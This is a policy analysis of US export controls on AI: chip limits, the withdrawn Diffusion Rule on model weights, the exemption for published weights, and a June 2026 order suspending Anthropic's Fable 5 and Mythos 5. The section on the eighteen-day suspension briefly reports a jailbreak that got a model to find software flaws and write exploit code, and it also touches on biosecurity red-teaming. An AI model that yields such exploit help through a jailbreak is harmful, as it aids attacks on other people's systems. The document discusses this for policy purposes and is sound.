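Events since then have partly supported the foundation's argument. Chinese companies have released a series of strong models, which the argument allows for, but they are still short of chips. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in August 2026, opposes a strategy of denial and expects chip restrictions to gain only "a handful of years". But the two sides are closer on chips than they appear, since Rostoum also calls computing power the deciding factor and notes that Huawei can make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American plants can produce.

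Chips are needed to make and run a model independently, so someone who wants to control possession can support restrictions on them without wanting to deny anyone a chatbot. The main disagreement is about hosted access. If access builds power, an American company that serves a Chinese chip designer is helping a rival, however carefully it monitors the account. The company can end the service in a crisis, but the designer will keep any chip designs the service helped improve.

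The argument for denying access therefore seems stronger for a rival whose army is closely tied to its industry, at least in sensitive sectors. It is much weaker for most other countries. The foundation itself recommends measures "narrowly targeted on China" and wants American companies to publish leading open models for the rest of the world to use.

### American policy since July 2025

The Trump administration has adopted a version of this division between partners and rivals. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan combined exports of American AI to allies with stricter enforcement of the chip controls (Baker Botts, *President Releases America's AI Action Plan*). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw this as a marked change from the Biden administration's reliance on restriction. The White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025), signed on 23 July, aims to have American AI technologies, standards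 and governance models "adopted worldwide".

The order led to an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign customers a package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department's call for proposals in April 2026 excluded Chinese companies and technology (Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). The department had received 78 applications by July (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026), and it chose the first 33 packages in November. American diplomats will offer these to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The chosen groups also get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase lets companies apply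 for help with single deals without offering the whole package.

The Action Plan told agencies to support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", as quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives an example of such conditions from 23 November. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI.) Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with rules on physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Eight days earlier, BIS had announced its rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries.

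Much of what the United States is exporting here is hardware, although the approach looks like controlling spread and use while encouraging access. American companies will operate data centres with up to 200,000 of the Qatari chips, which is fairly close to hosted access. The other 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. Washington can refuse to send more, but it cannot easily recover chips that QAI already has. If Qatar had instead bought subscriptions to American models, the supplier would have kept far more control.

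Toner raised a similar concern about an earlier plan to send the United Arab Emirates hundreds of thousands of chips. Companies argue that China will make the same deal if the United States does not, but Toner considers this "totally disconnected from the reality" of what China can supply. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) make a different criticism in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They argue that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

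Policy towards rivals has also been inconsistent. Chatham House notes that the administration relaxed its policy on selling H200 chips to Chinese firms, while imposing a 25 per cent tariff on the chips, before it restricted those firms' rental of chips abroad. Toner attributes part of the confusion to disagreement over what winning against China means. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined it as having the larger share of the chip market. Someone who defines it as having more computing power than China would want to sell China fewer chips.

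### Encryption, satellite navigation and the Cold War

Woodward and Rogoyski discuss three earlier attempts by governments to control strategic technologies. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition and restricted its export. The controls failed as academic papers and open-source software spread the methods abroad. American companies pressed for change, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Matthew Eitel, writing for CEPA in 2024, quotes a judgement that they left innocent internet users abroad less secure and damaged American competitiveness, with little evidence that they achieved their goals.

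The encryption controls are good evidence that denying access can be costly and can hurt friendly users, but not good evidence for controlling spread, because the government failed to stop encryption from spreading. The comparison with AI is closest for open-weight models, which people can also copy for almost nothing. It is weaker for closed models, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper and run it on a home computer, but could not train a frontier model that way.

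Satellite navigation is a more awkward precedent for supporters of hosted access. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together these projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to make even allies build alternatives. Hosting appeals to the supplier's government because the service can be withdrawn, but that also gives customers a reason to leave.

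Fear of being cut off was probably not the only motive, since Russia and China had military reasons to want their own satellites whatever Washington promised. Frontier AI is also harder to duplicate. A satellite system is a large but finite project, while the cost of keeping up in AI rises every year. Woodward and Rogoyski find no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. An ally worried about losing access is therefore more likely to download a Chinese model, which it can do in an afternoon, than to build an AI equivalent of Galileo.

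During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has coordinated controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996. COCOM shows that allies can maintain joint restrictions against a common rival for decades, but it covered machines and blueprints. The order of June 2026 covered a running service, a change that Woodward and Rogoyski describe as one "from controlling things to controlling relationships", and COCOM's record does not show that allies could jointly restrict a hosted model.

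Chinese companies also publish capable models that anyone can download, whereas the Soviet Union could not offer other countries a free substitute for most of what COCOM withheld. New controls are hard to agree on through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. A common rule on advanced chips would probably have to start with a smaller group, such as the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies make much of what the chip industry depends on.

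## Controls on model weights and the exemption for published ones

The Biden administration wrote a version of this approach into export law in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was the first American attempt to control who could possess an advanced AI model. It limited where companies could keep the weights of the most powerful closed models and who could receive a copy, but still let people abroad use those models over the internet. It did not restrict published weights.

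BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Its details still matter because anyone who wants to control weights again will face the same choices.

### Why BIS controlled weights and chips together

BIS focused on weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's design and supporting code, or competitors work them out, but producing the weights takes a long and expensive training run. BIS reasoned that a hostile government with neither the weights nor the chips would find it much harder to get a frontier model, so the rule restricted both.

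The chip controls sorted the world into three tiers. Companies from eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy advanced chips without a licence. BIS kept its existing strict rules for the D:5 countries and Macau. Every other country was in the middle tier and had a default allowance for 2025 to 2027 of roughly 50,000 of the best chips then on sale. A middle-tier government could double its allowance by reaching a security arrangement with Washington, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

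Data-centre companies in the middle tier could apply for much larger allowances. BIS set these about twelve months behind the computing power it expected frontier training to need. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained good models of its own, but about a generation late.

### Which models the rule covered

The rule added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic).

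Under the rule's counting method, training a simple network takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. For each piece of data, each weight takes about two operations when the model processes it and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion pieces of text, would therefore take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting the data did not.

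BIS chose 10^26 because companies were already storing the weights of smaller models worldwide, and foreign developers offered comparable models. American officials expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS accepted that computing power was only a proxy for a model's abilities and that better ways to measure them might appear.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy that quickly becomes outdated. At the rate of improvement that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a developer could match a model trained with that many operations two years later with an eighth as many, and the entry would not cover the new model.

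The rule closed one loophole, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one to gain some of its ability while staying under the threshold. If more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to its own model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too. A model that took 6 × 10^25 operations could exceed the threshold if enough of its training used unpublished data from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26. These requirements did not apply if the developer published the new model's weights.

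BIS also tied the threshold to the best open-weight model. If matching this model on widely used benchmarks would take 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt, even if they used more than 10^26. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better one. Improvements in training methods would not bring the threshold back down.

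Under this exemption, a Chinese company that published a very strong model would have loosened American controls on every weaker American model. That makes sense if the aim is to stop capabilities from spreading, since the capability would already have spread. It also means that the reach of American controls would have depended partly on decisions made in China.

Developers who fine-tuned an open-weight model could keep their version private without coming under the rule, as long as the added training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the figure for matching the best open model, whichever was higher. (The explanation printed with the rule gave 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself had the higher number.) A hospital adapting a downloaded model would have stayed far below this limit.

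Finally, if a foreign developer trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to American export law, the rule made the model's weights subject to that law too. BIS found that many foreign developers of advanced models used such chips or planned to.

### Who could hold the weights

Exporting controlled weights required a licence for every destination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would normally approve applications for the eighteen allies and refuse them for customers headquartered anywhere else. Most transfers to allied companies would not have needed an application, because an exception let companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country hold the weights anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries if they stored them securely.

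The rule was less strict about staff. Permanent employees of American and allied companies could work with the weights whatever their nationality, and their access did not count as a deemed export. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 at first had no such exemption.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the demanding storage conditions. The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used. The data centre needed an annual outside security audit, windowless server rooms, and either constant patrols or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. It had to turn away job applicants who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of a D:5 country.

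Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the whole file within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow interface through it, such as one for asking the model questions. For a closed model as large as Kimi K3, that speed is about 180 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections, so almost any ordinary connection to the weights would have needed the narrow interface.

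BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API. It wrote that it was focusing on the "physical locations" of weights and large groups of chips so that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models. The White House described the rule more loosely, as constraining hostile countries from "accessing advanced AI systems". The weight control was meant only to stop those countries from possessing the systems.

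### One model in three places

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and that matching the best open-weight model would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The rule covers the developer's model. Germany is on the list of allies, and Poland is in the middle tier.

| What the developer does | Does it need a licence? | Do the storage conditions apply? | Who possesses the model? |
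|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a copy in its own data centre in Germany | No, under the exception | Yes | The developer |
| Sells a copy to a German bank | No, under the exception | Yes | The developer and the bank |
| Keeps a copy in its own data centre in Poland | No, under the exception | Yes | The developer |
| Sells a copy to a Polish bank | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse | BIS could set conditions if it granted a licence | The developer, and the bank if BIS agreed |
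| Lets the Polish bank use the model over the internet | No | Only to a data centre abroad that holds the weights | The developer |
| Publishes the weights | No | No | Anyone who downloads them |

Where a company had its headquarters mattered more than where it kept the weights. An American developer could run its model in Warsaw, but a Polish bank could not normally have bought a copy to run in the same building. Keeping the copy in Frankfurt would not have helped, because the bank would still have been headquartered in Poland.

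Publishing this model would have removed the restrictions on it and on others. If published training methods were as efficient as the developer's own, the exemption threshold would have risen to roughly 3 × 10^26 operations, and the rule would no longer have covered rival closed models below that figure.

### The published exclusion

The exemption predates this rule. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulation gives libraries, open conferences and public websites as examples. It also covers a manuscript sent to a journal, if the author intends the journal to publish it. A developer who posts weights on a public website does not have to ask BIS for permission or notify it.

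The wording excludes some releases. If a developer sends weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass the weights on, it has not published them. Weights that anyone can download and copy probably do count as published, even if the developer bans military use, because the test concerns restrictions on sharing, not on use.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists contain a similar exemption for software and technology "in the public domain", which they define in nearly the same way. Copyright alone does not disqualify software from this exemption. A country that wanted to control published weights would therefore have to go beyond the lists it shares with other members.

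Such exemptions have a fairly clear practical purpose, since a licence requirement cannot keep a paper from foreign readers who already have it. They also let scientists publish and speak at conferences without asking permission, and they keep regulators out of most disputes over free speech.

The American exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software remains under the EAR, and so do files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS can evidently narrow the exclusion when it worries about what people can do with a file. Model weights are more like the gun files than like a scientific paper, because someone with the right machine can use them directly, although they have far more legitimate uses than the gun files do.

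In the Diffusion Rule, BIS called exempting open weights its "general practice", but also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, because the open models' developers had used less computing power and lacked some private improvements in method. It also thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", because small research groups could study safety and cyber defence, and small companies could build products that the large developers had not, such as specialised translation tools.

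### The charge of inconsistency

Critics found it strange to put the heaviest burden on developers who were already guarding their models. Gomes argues that the exemptions made the control "largely symbolic", since models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen automatically qualified for the exclusion for published models. The storage conditions require guards and windowless rooms, but they also exempt "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. Our imaginary developer could therefore give its model to everyone in the world, including the Chinese army, even though it could not normally sell one copy to a Polish bank.

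The usual reply is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024) made this argument to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was preparing a report on open weights. CDT also called for more rigorous research into particular risks.

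The NTIA report, published in July 2024, found that open weights let more people take part in AI development, weakened a few large companies' hold on the market, and let users keep their data private. Its *Public Safety* chapter warned that open weights could also put dangerous capabilities in more hands and make safeguards easier to remove. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency recommended monitoring these risks without immediately restricting publication. Because NTIA saw closed models as a guide to what open ones would later be able to do, it also wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and to require them where it had the authority.

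The marginal-risk argument works well for models no better than those already in circulation. BIS applied it to closed models too, exempting any that were weaker than the best open one. The argument is much weaker when a developer publishes a model more capable than anything the public already has, because that release may add a great deal of risk. The rule would have allowed such a release. BIS was relying partly on a forecast that nobody was about to publish such a model, and the words "for now" suggest it knew that could change.

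The charge of inconsistency seems right about new releases but wrong about old ones. The rule was a reasonable defence against theft and unwise sales, but it could not stop a developer from choosing to publish. It may also have made little difference to unwise sales, since BIS observed that developers of the most advanced closed models already controlled access to them tightly.

The same argument has returned over a newer federal framework for reviewing the risks of frontier models, which covers closed models but not open ones. Forkast objects that the government would review a dangerous capability in a closed model but not an identical one in an open model. The administration has signalled that this could change. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish.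 Such a requirement is easier to defend than an export licence for publication, because a safety review can take place before release and does not depend on identifying a foreign recipient.

### The rule's withdrawal and what remains

Allies objected mainly to the chip limits. The list of favoured countries included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, omitting Poland and Portugal, among others, even though goods move freely within the bloc. The European Commission complained as soon as the rule appeared, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The weight control raised the same problem on a smaller scale, since a Polish company and a German one would have received opposite answers to the same request.

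The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 comments on the rule by mid-May 2025. By then the Trump administration had shelved it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it. The rest of the 2026 rule covers chips and rented computing power.

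That ended the only general licence requirement written specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights still appear to fall under the EAR as ordinary technology, so the Entity List and the end-use controls should apply to them. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* notes that BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 under which some AI-related transactions may need a licence. But for an ordinary commercial customer in India or Poland, the main obstacle to getting a copy of a closed frontier model is now probably the developer's reluctance to share it.

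BIS could bring back a control on closed weights quickly. The Export Control Reform Act lets it add items to the Control List by final rule, without first asking for public comment, which is how it introduced 4E091. Extending such a control to published weights would be harder, since BIS would have to narrow its exclusion for them and probably defend the change in court against a free-speech challenge. BIS can also act against a single company without a general rule, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

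## Controls on access to hosted models

BIS designed the Diffusion Rule to keep closed weights away from rivals while still letting people everywhere use the models. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department restricted the use of two models whose weights no customer had held. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to cut off access to a working AI model.

### The eighteen days

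Anthropic first released a Mythos model in April 2026, only to Project Glasswing, a group of selected companies and agencies that used it to fix flaws in their own systems and browsers, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse, and anyone could sign up for it.

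Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards. It got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about the researchers' report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

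Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

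Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how. The jailbreak appears to have been the immediate cause, but the two sides described it very differently. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

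Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. The company later tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

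Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

The government's case is harder to assess. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Based on the public evidence, the order seems out of proportion to the jailbreak, but officials may have had information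 they did not publish.

Some observers suspected that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein also notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This evidence doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. Whatever the motive, restricting one model does little to keep the capability from a foreign intelligence service if comparable models stay available.

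Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, as well as for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June he lifted the requirement on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

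Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, but it was still coordinating with the government over who should get the model, so an informal control had at least partly replaced the formal one.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier, which CAISI tested, stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The dispute had begun with a ban on certain users, and it ended with this tighter limit on what any user could do. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing.

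### The effects abroad

The shutdown hit companies and agencies in allied countries that were using the models to defend their networks. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), the European Commission warned that American controls "should not be discriminatory". CEPA described Europeans as angry and thought the order had hurt cyber defenders more than attackers.

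Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, since it may have reflected a real security concern or a misguided response to one. He is probably right about the intention, as the order did not single out Europe and Americans lost the models too. But the motive is little comfort to a customer deciding whether to depend on an American supplier, because a hospital in Poland, for example, would lose its model the same evening either way.

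The order also clashed with the administration's drive to export AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the order showed the thinking behind the American AI Exports Program no longer mattered to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). That was too strong, since the administration continued the programme, but it seems reasonable to worry that the order will weaken the programme. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, expects it to conflict with other countries' growing desire for their own AI. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that buyers who lose access will accept inferior substitutes because they are better than nothing.

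Eighteen days were too few to test that warning, because a large company can take months to change suppliers and the model was available again before most could have switched. The order also did not test the effect of denying foreigners AI altogether, since Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products remained available. Nobody has shown publicly that the order prevented an attack, or that anyone was about to use Fable for one.

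The episode is much better evidence about how controls work in practice. One letter to one company made a model unavailable worldwide within hours, without help from any foreign government. No control on chips or published weights could have done that. The letter was aimed at foreigners, but the company could not tell which users were foreign, so Americans lost access too. A company that already checked its customers' identities might have kept serving Americans, which would have made the order less politically damaging at home. The episode doesn't show whether Washington could have kept the models off for a year. That depends partly on whether the order was legal.

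### Does remote use count as an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person worldwide. The risk of an item reaching Russian military intelligence does not obviously explain a licence requirement for civilians in countries such as Denmark.

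A licence requirement for exports applies only if something is exported. Lutnick's letter referred to sending or taking the models out of the United States and to releasing them to foreign persons inside the country. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it is unclear whether this wording covered someone who only types questions into a hosted model, but Anthropic acted as though it did.

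BIS had taken a different view of cloud services for seventeen years. When a company asked about renting out computing capacity over the internet, BIS (2009) issued an opinion that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any goods, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

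BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this to software that people use online without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, so the software never leaves. BIS applied this even to foreign government users of certain encryption software. Mayer Brown lists a third opinion, from 2011, and says companies have relied widely on all three, which were still on the agency's website when the letter went out.

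Even under these opinions, a cloud provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist a chemical or biological weapons programme, or certain countries' missile programmes. In 2014 BIS added that cloud software might involve an export of technology even though it involved no export of software, but did not specify the circumstances.

To defend the June order, the government would probably have had to argue that using a model releases the technology inside it. For a user in Toronto, the question is whether Anthropic sent the model out of the country, and it seems to have sent only the text of an answer. For a Canadian in Chicago, the question is whether using the model counts as a release, and therefore as a deemed export, which Harvard Law Review doubts. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access,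 because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

The government could reply that a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train a similar model on them. Harvard Law Review compares this to reverse-engineering ordinary software. With a lot of effort, engineers can sometimes recover something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model should not make every question to it an export. This argument seems persuasive for ordinary users but less so for a customer who really is copying the model, though the June order did not distinguish between them.

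Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published exclusion, because so many people could use the models. That argument looks weak, because the exclusion applies only if there are no restrictions on passing the model on. Anyone could buy access to Fable, but not copy the model itself or pass it on.

Congress had been working on the gap before these events. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. Its sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that BIS lacked power over remote use in general. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of this, since legislatures sometimes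 pass laws just to remove doubt.

The law's effect on AI models would depend heavily on its final wording. According to IAPS, the House text appears to cover software that people use online, which would give BIS clear authority over access to American models. The Senate version covers only rented computing infrastructure, and only for customers tied to a few countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

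The Treasury's sanctions law is an even weaker basis for the order than the EAR, according to Harvard Law Review. The law already covers some cloud services for Russia, but it protects "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

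Four House members from both parties had also written to Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that the emerging-technology provision requires, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. Kessler later told Congress that is-informed letters do not need the interagency review that licence applications get. That describes BIS's usual practice, but it does not answer whether Lutnick followed the process the provision requires.

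On balance, the existing rules seem not to treat sending a question to a hosted model as an export of the model, but whether they control the model's output is a separate question.

### When the answer is the export

The EAR define technology by its content, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) define "technical data" in much the same way. Just Security concludes that if a foreign user receives the design of a missile guidance system, somebody has legally exported it, whether an engineer or an AI model worked it out.

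Just Security places responsibility for export violations on the company that built and runs the model, because that company decides who gets an account and what safeguards to install. Civil liability for these violations is strict, meaning that a company can be liable without being at fault, so a user's jailbreak does not automatically relieve the developer of responsibility.

BIS's old cloud opinions protect AI companies much better when they provide access to a model than when the model's outputs are exported. In its 2009 opinion, BIS held that a cloud provider is generally not the exporter of data that customers produce on its machines and then export. But those customers supplied their own data and chose which programs to run, and the provider could not see what they were running. An AI developer's model supplies the substance of the answer, and the developer can usually inspect that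 answer.

Many answers will fall under the exclusions for public information, because models learn largely from public text. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. An answer given to one user is also not itself available to the public, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

Applying these rules to each answer would be extremely hard. A specialist may need hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled, and the decision also depends on who receives it. The same passage might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia. A chatbot has to respond within seconds, and its users can lie about where they are. If developers instead blocked every subject on the control lists, they would turn away huge numbers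 of legitimate engineers and students, who could use a Chinese model instead.

Just Security therefore proposes that the agencies demand strict compliance on the most dangerous subjects and be more flexible about everything else. The agencies would also consider whether foreign models already provide the same information, and give companies incentives to build good internal controls. This is a control on use, and it is far narrower than the June order. The proposal seems sensible, but someone still has to decide which subjects count as most dangerous and how many failures a developer may have before it faces a penalty.

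### Biosecurity testing with foreign experts

Controls on outputs can hinder testing for dangerous outputs. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to try to get that help from it and record the results. Many of the best specialists are not American. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American tester in Washington who sends results to a British colleague in California. If the results contain controlled information, the law treats the message as an export to Britain.

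How large the obstacle is depends on which rules apply. Under the EAR, companies don't need a licence to share some controlled biological technology with people from the 43 members of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. ITAR is much stricter. Nearly every transfer needs State Department authorisation, and the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover information about biological agents.

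A first authorisation can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks. They can wait, use only American testers, or test less. Both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years, so the worst delays probably come when a company brings in a new specialist rather than on every test.

American testers also face some uncertainty. A researcher who gets a model to describe work on biological weapons might wonder whether doing so violates the ban on US persons supporting such work. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, but they want BIS to say so.

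There is still little evidence that export controls have harmed safety testing. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that they were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", which suggests that at least one leading developer considers them a problem. But Bloomfield and colleagues do not count any tests that companies delayed or cut short. They also see a benefit in the rules, because a developer that might be liable for its model's answers has a reason to find out what those answers are.

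They propose guidance written for this kind of testing, plus an exception for approved organisations that work with specialists from low-risk countries, keep records and accept audits. This would remove most of the difficulty without giving foreign users in general more information.

### Narrower ways to control access

The June order used nationality as a proxy for danger. Other controls use different information about the user or the request, and they affect different people. The table compares how the controls would affect four people who might want to use a model like Fable, assuming each control works as written.

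| | June order | Identity checks that exclude embargoed countries | List of trusted users | Refusal of dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank clerk in Brazil drafting a letter | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Engineer in Japan looking for flaws in a power company's software | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed if the company is on the list | Often blocked |
| Chinese government hacker with a convincing false American identity | Blocked by law, but hard to detect | Probably gets through | Blocked | Blocked, unless a jailbreak works |
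| American criminal planning a break-in | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked, unless a jailbreak works |

Identity checks work best on business customers, since a company's ownership and headquarters are fairly easy to look up. Individuals are much harder to check because neither a payment card nor an internet address reveals citizenship, and verifying it could mean requiring a passport to use a chatbot. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality.

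Even checks on businesses have gaps. A restricted Chinese company can legally use American models through an unrestricted subsidiary in Singapore, according to the Atlantic Council. The Council also raises the claim that Moonshot's Kimi K3 gained some of its ability by copying from American models. The chip controls already depend on where a buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a rule for hosted models could do the same, though it would not stop a spy who uses someone else's account.

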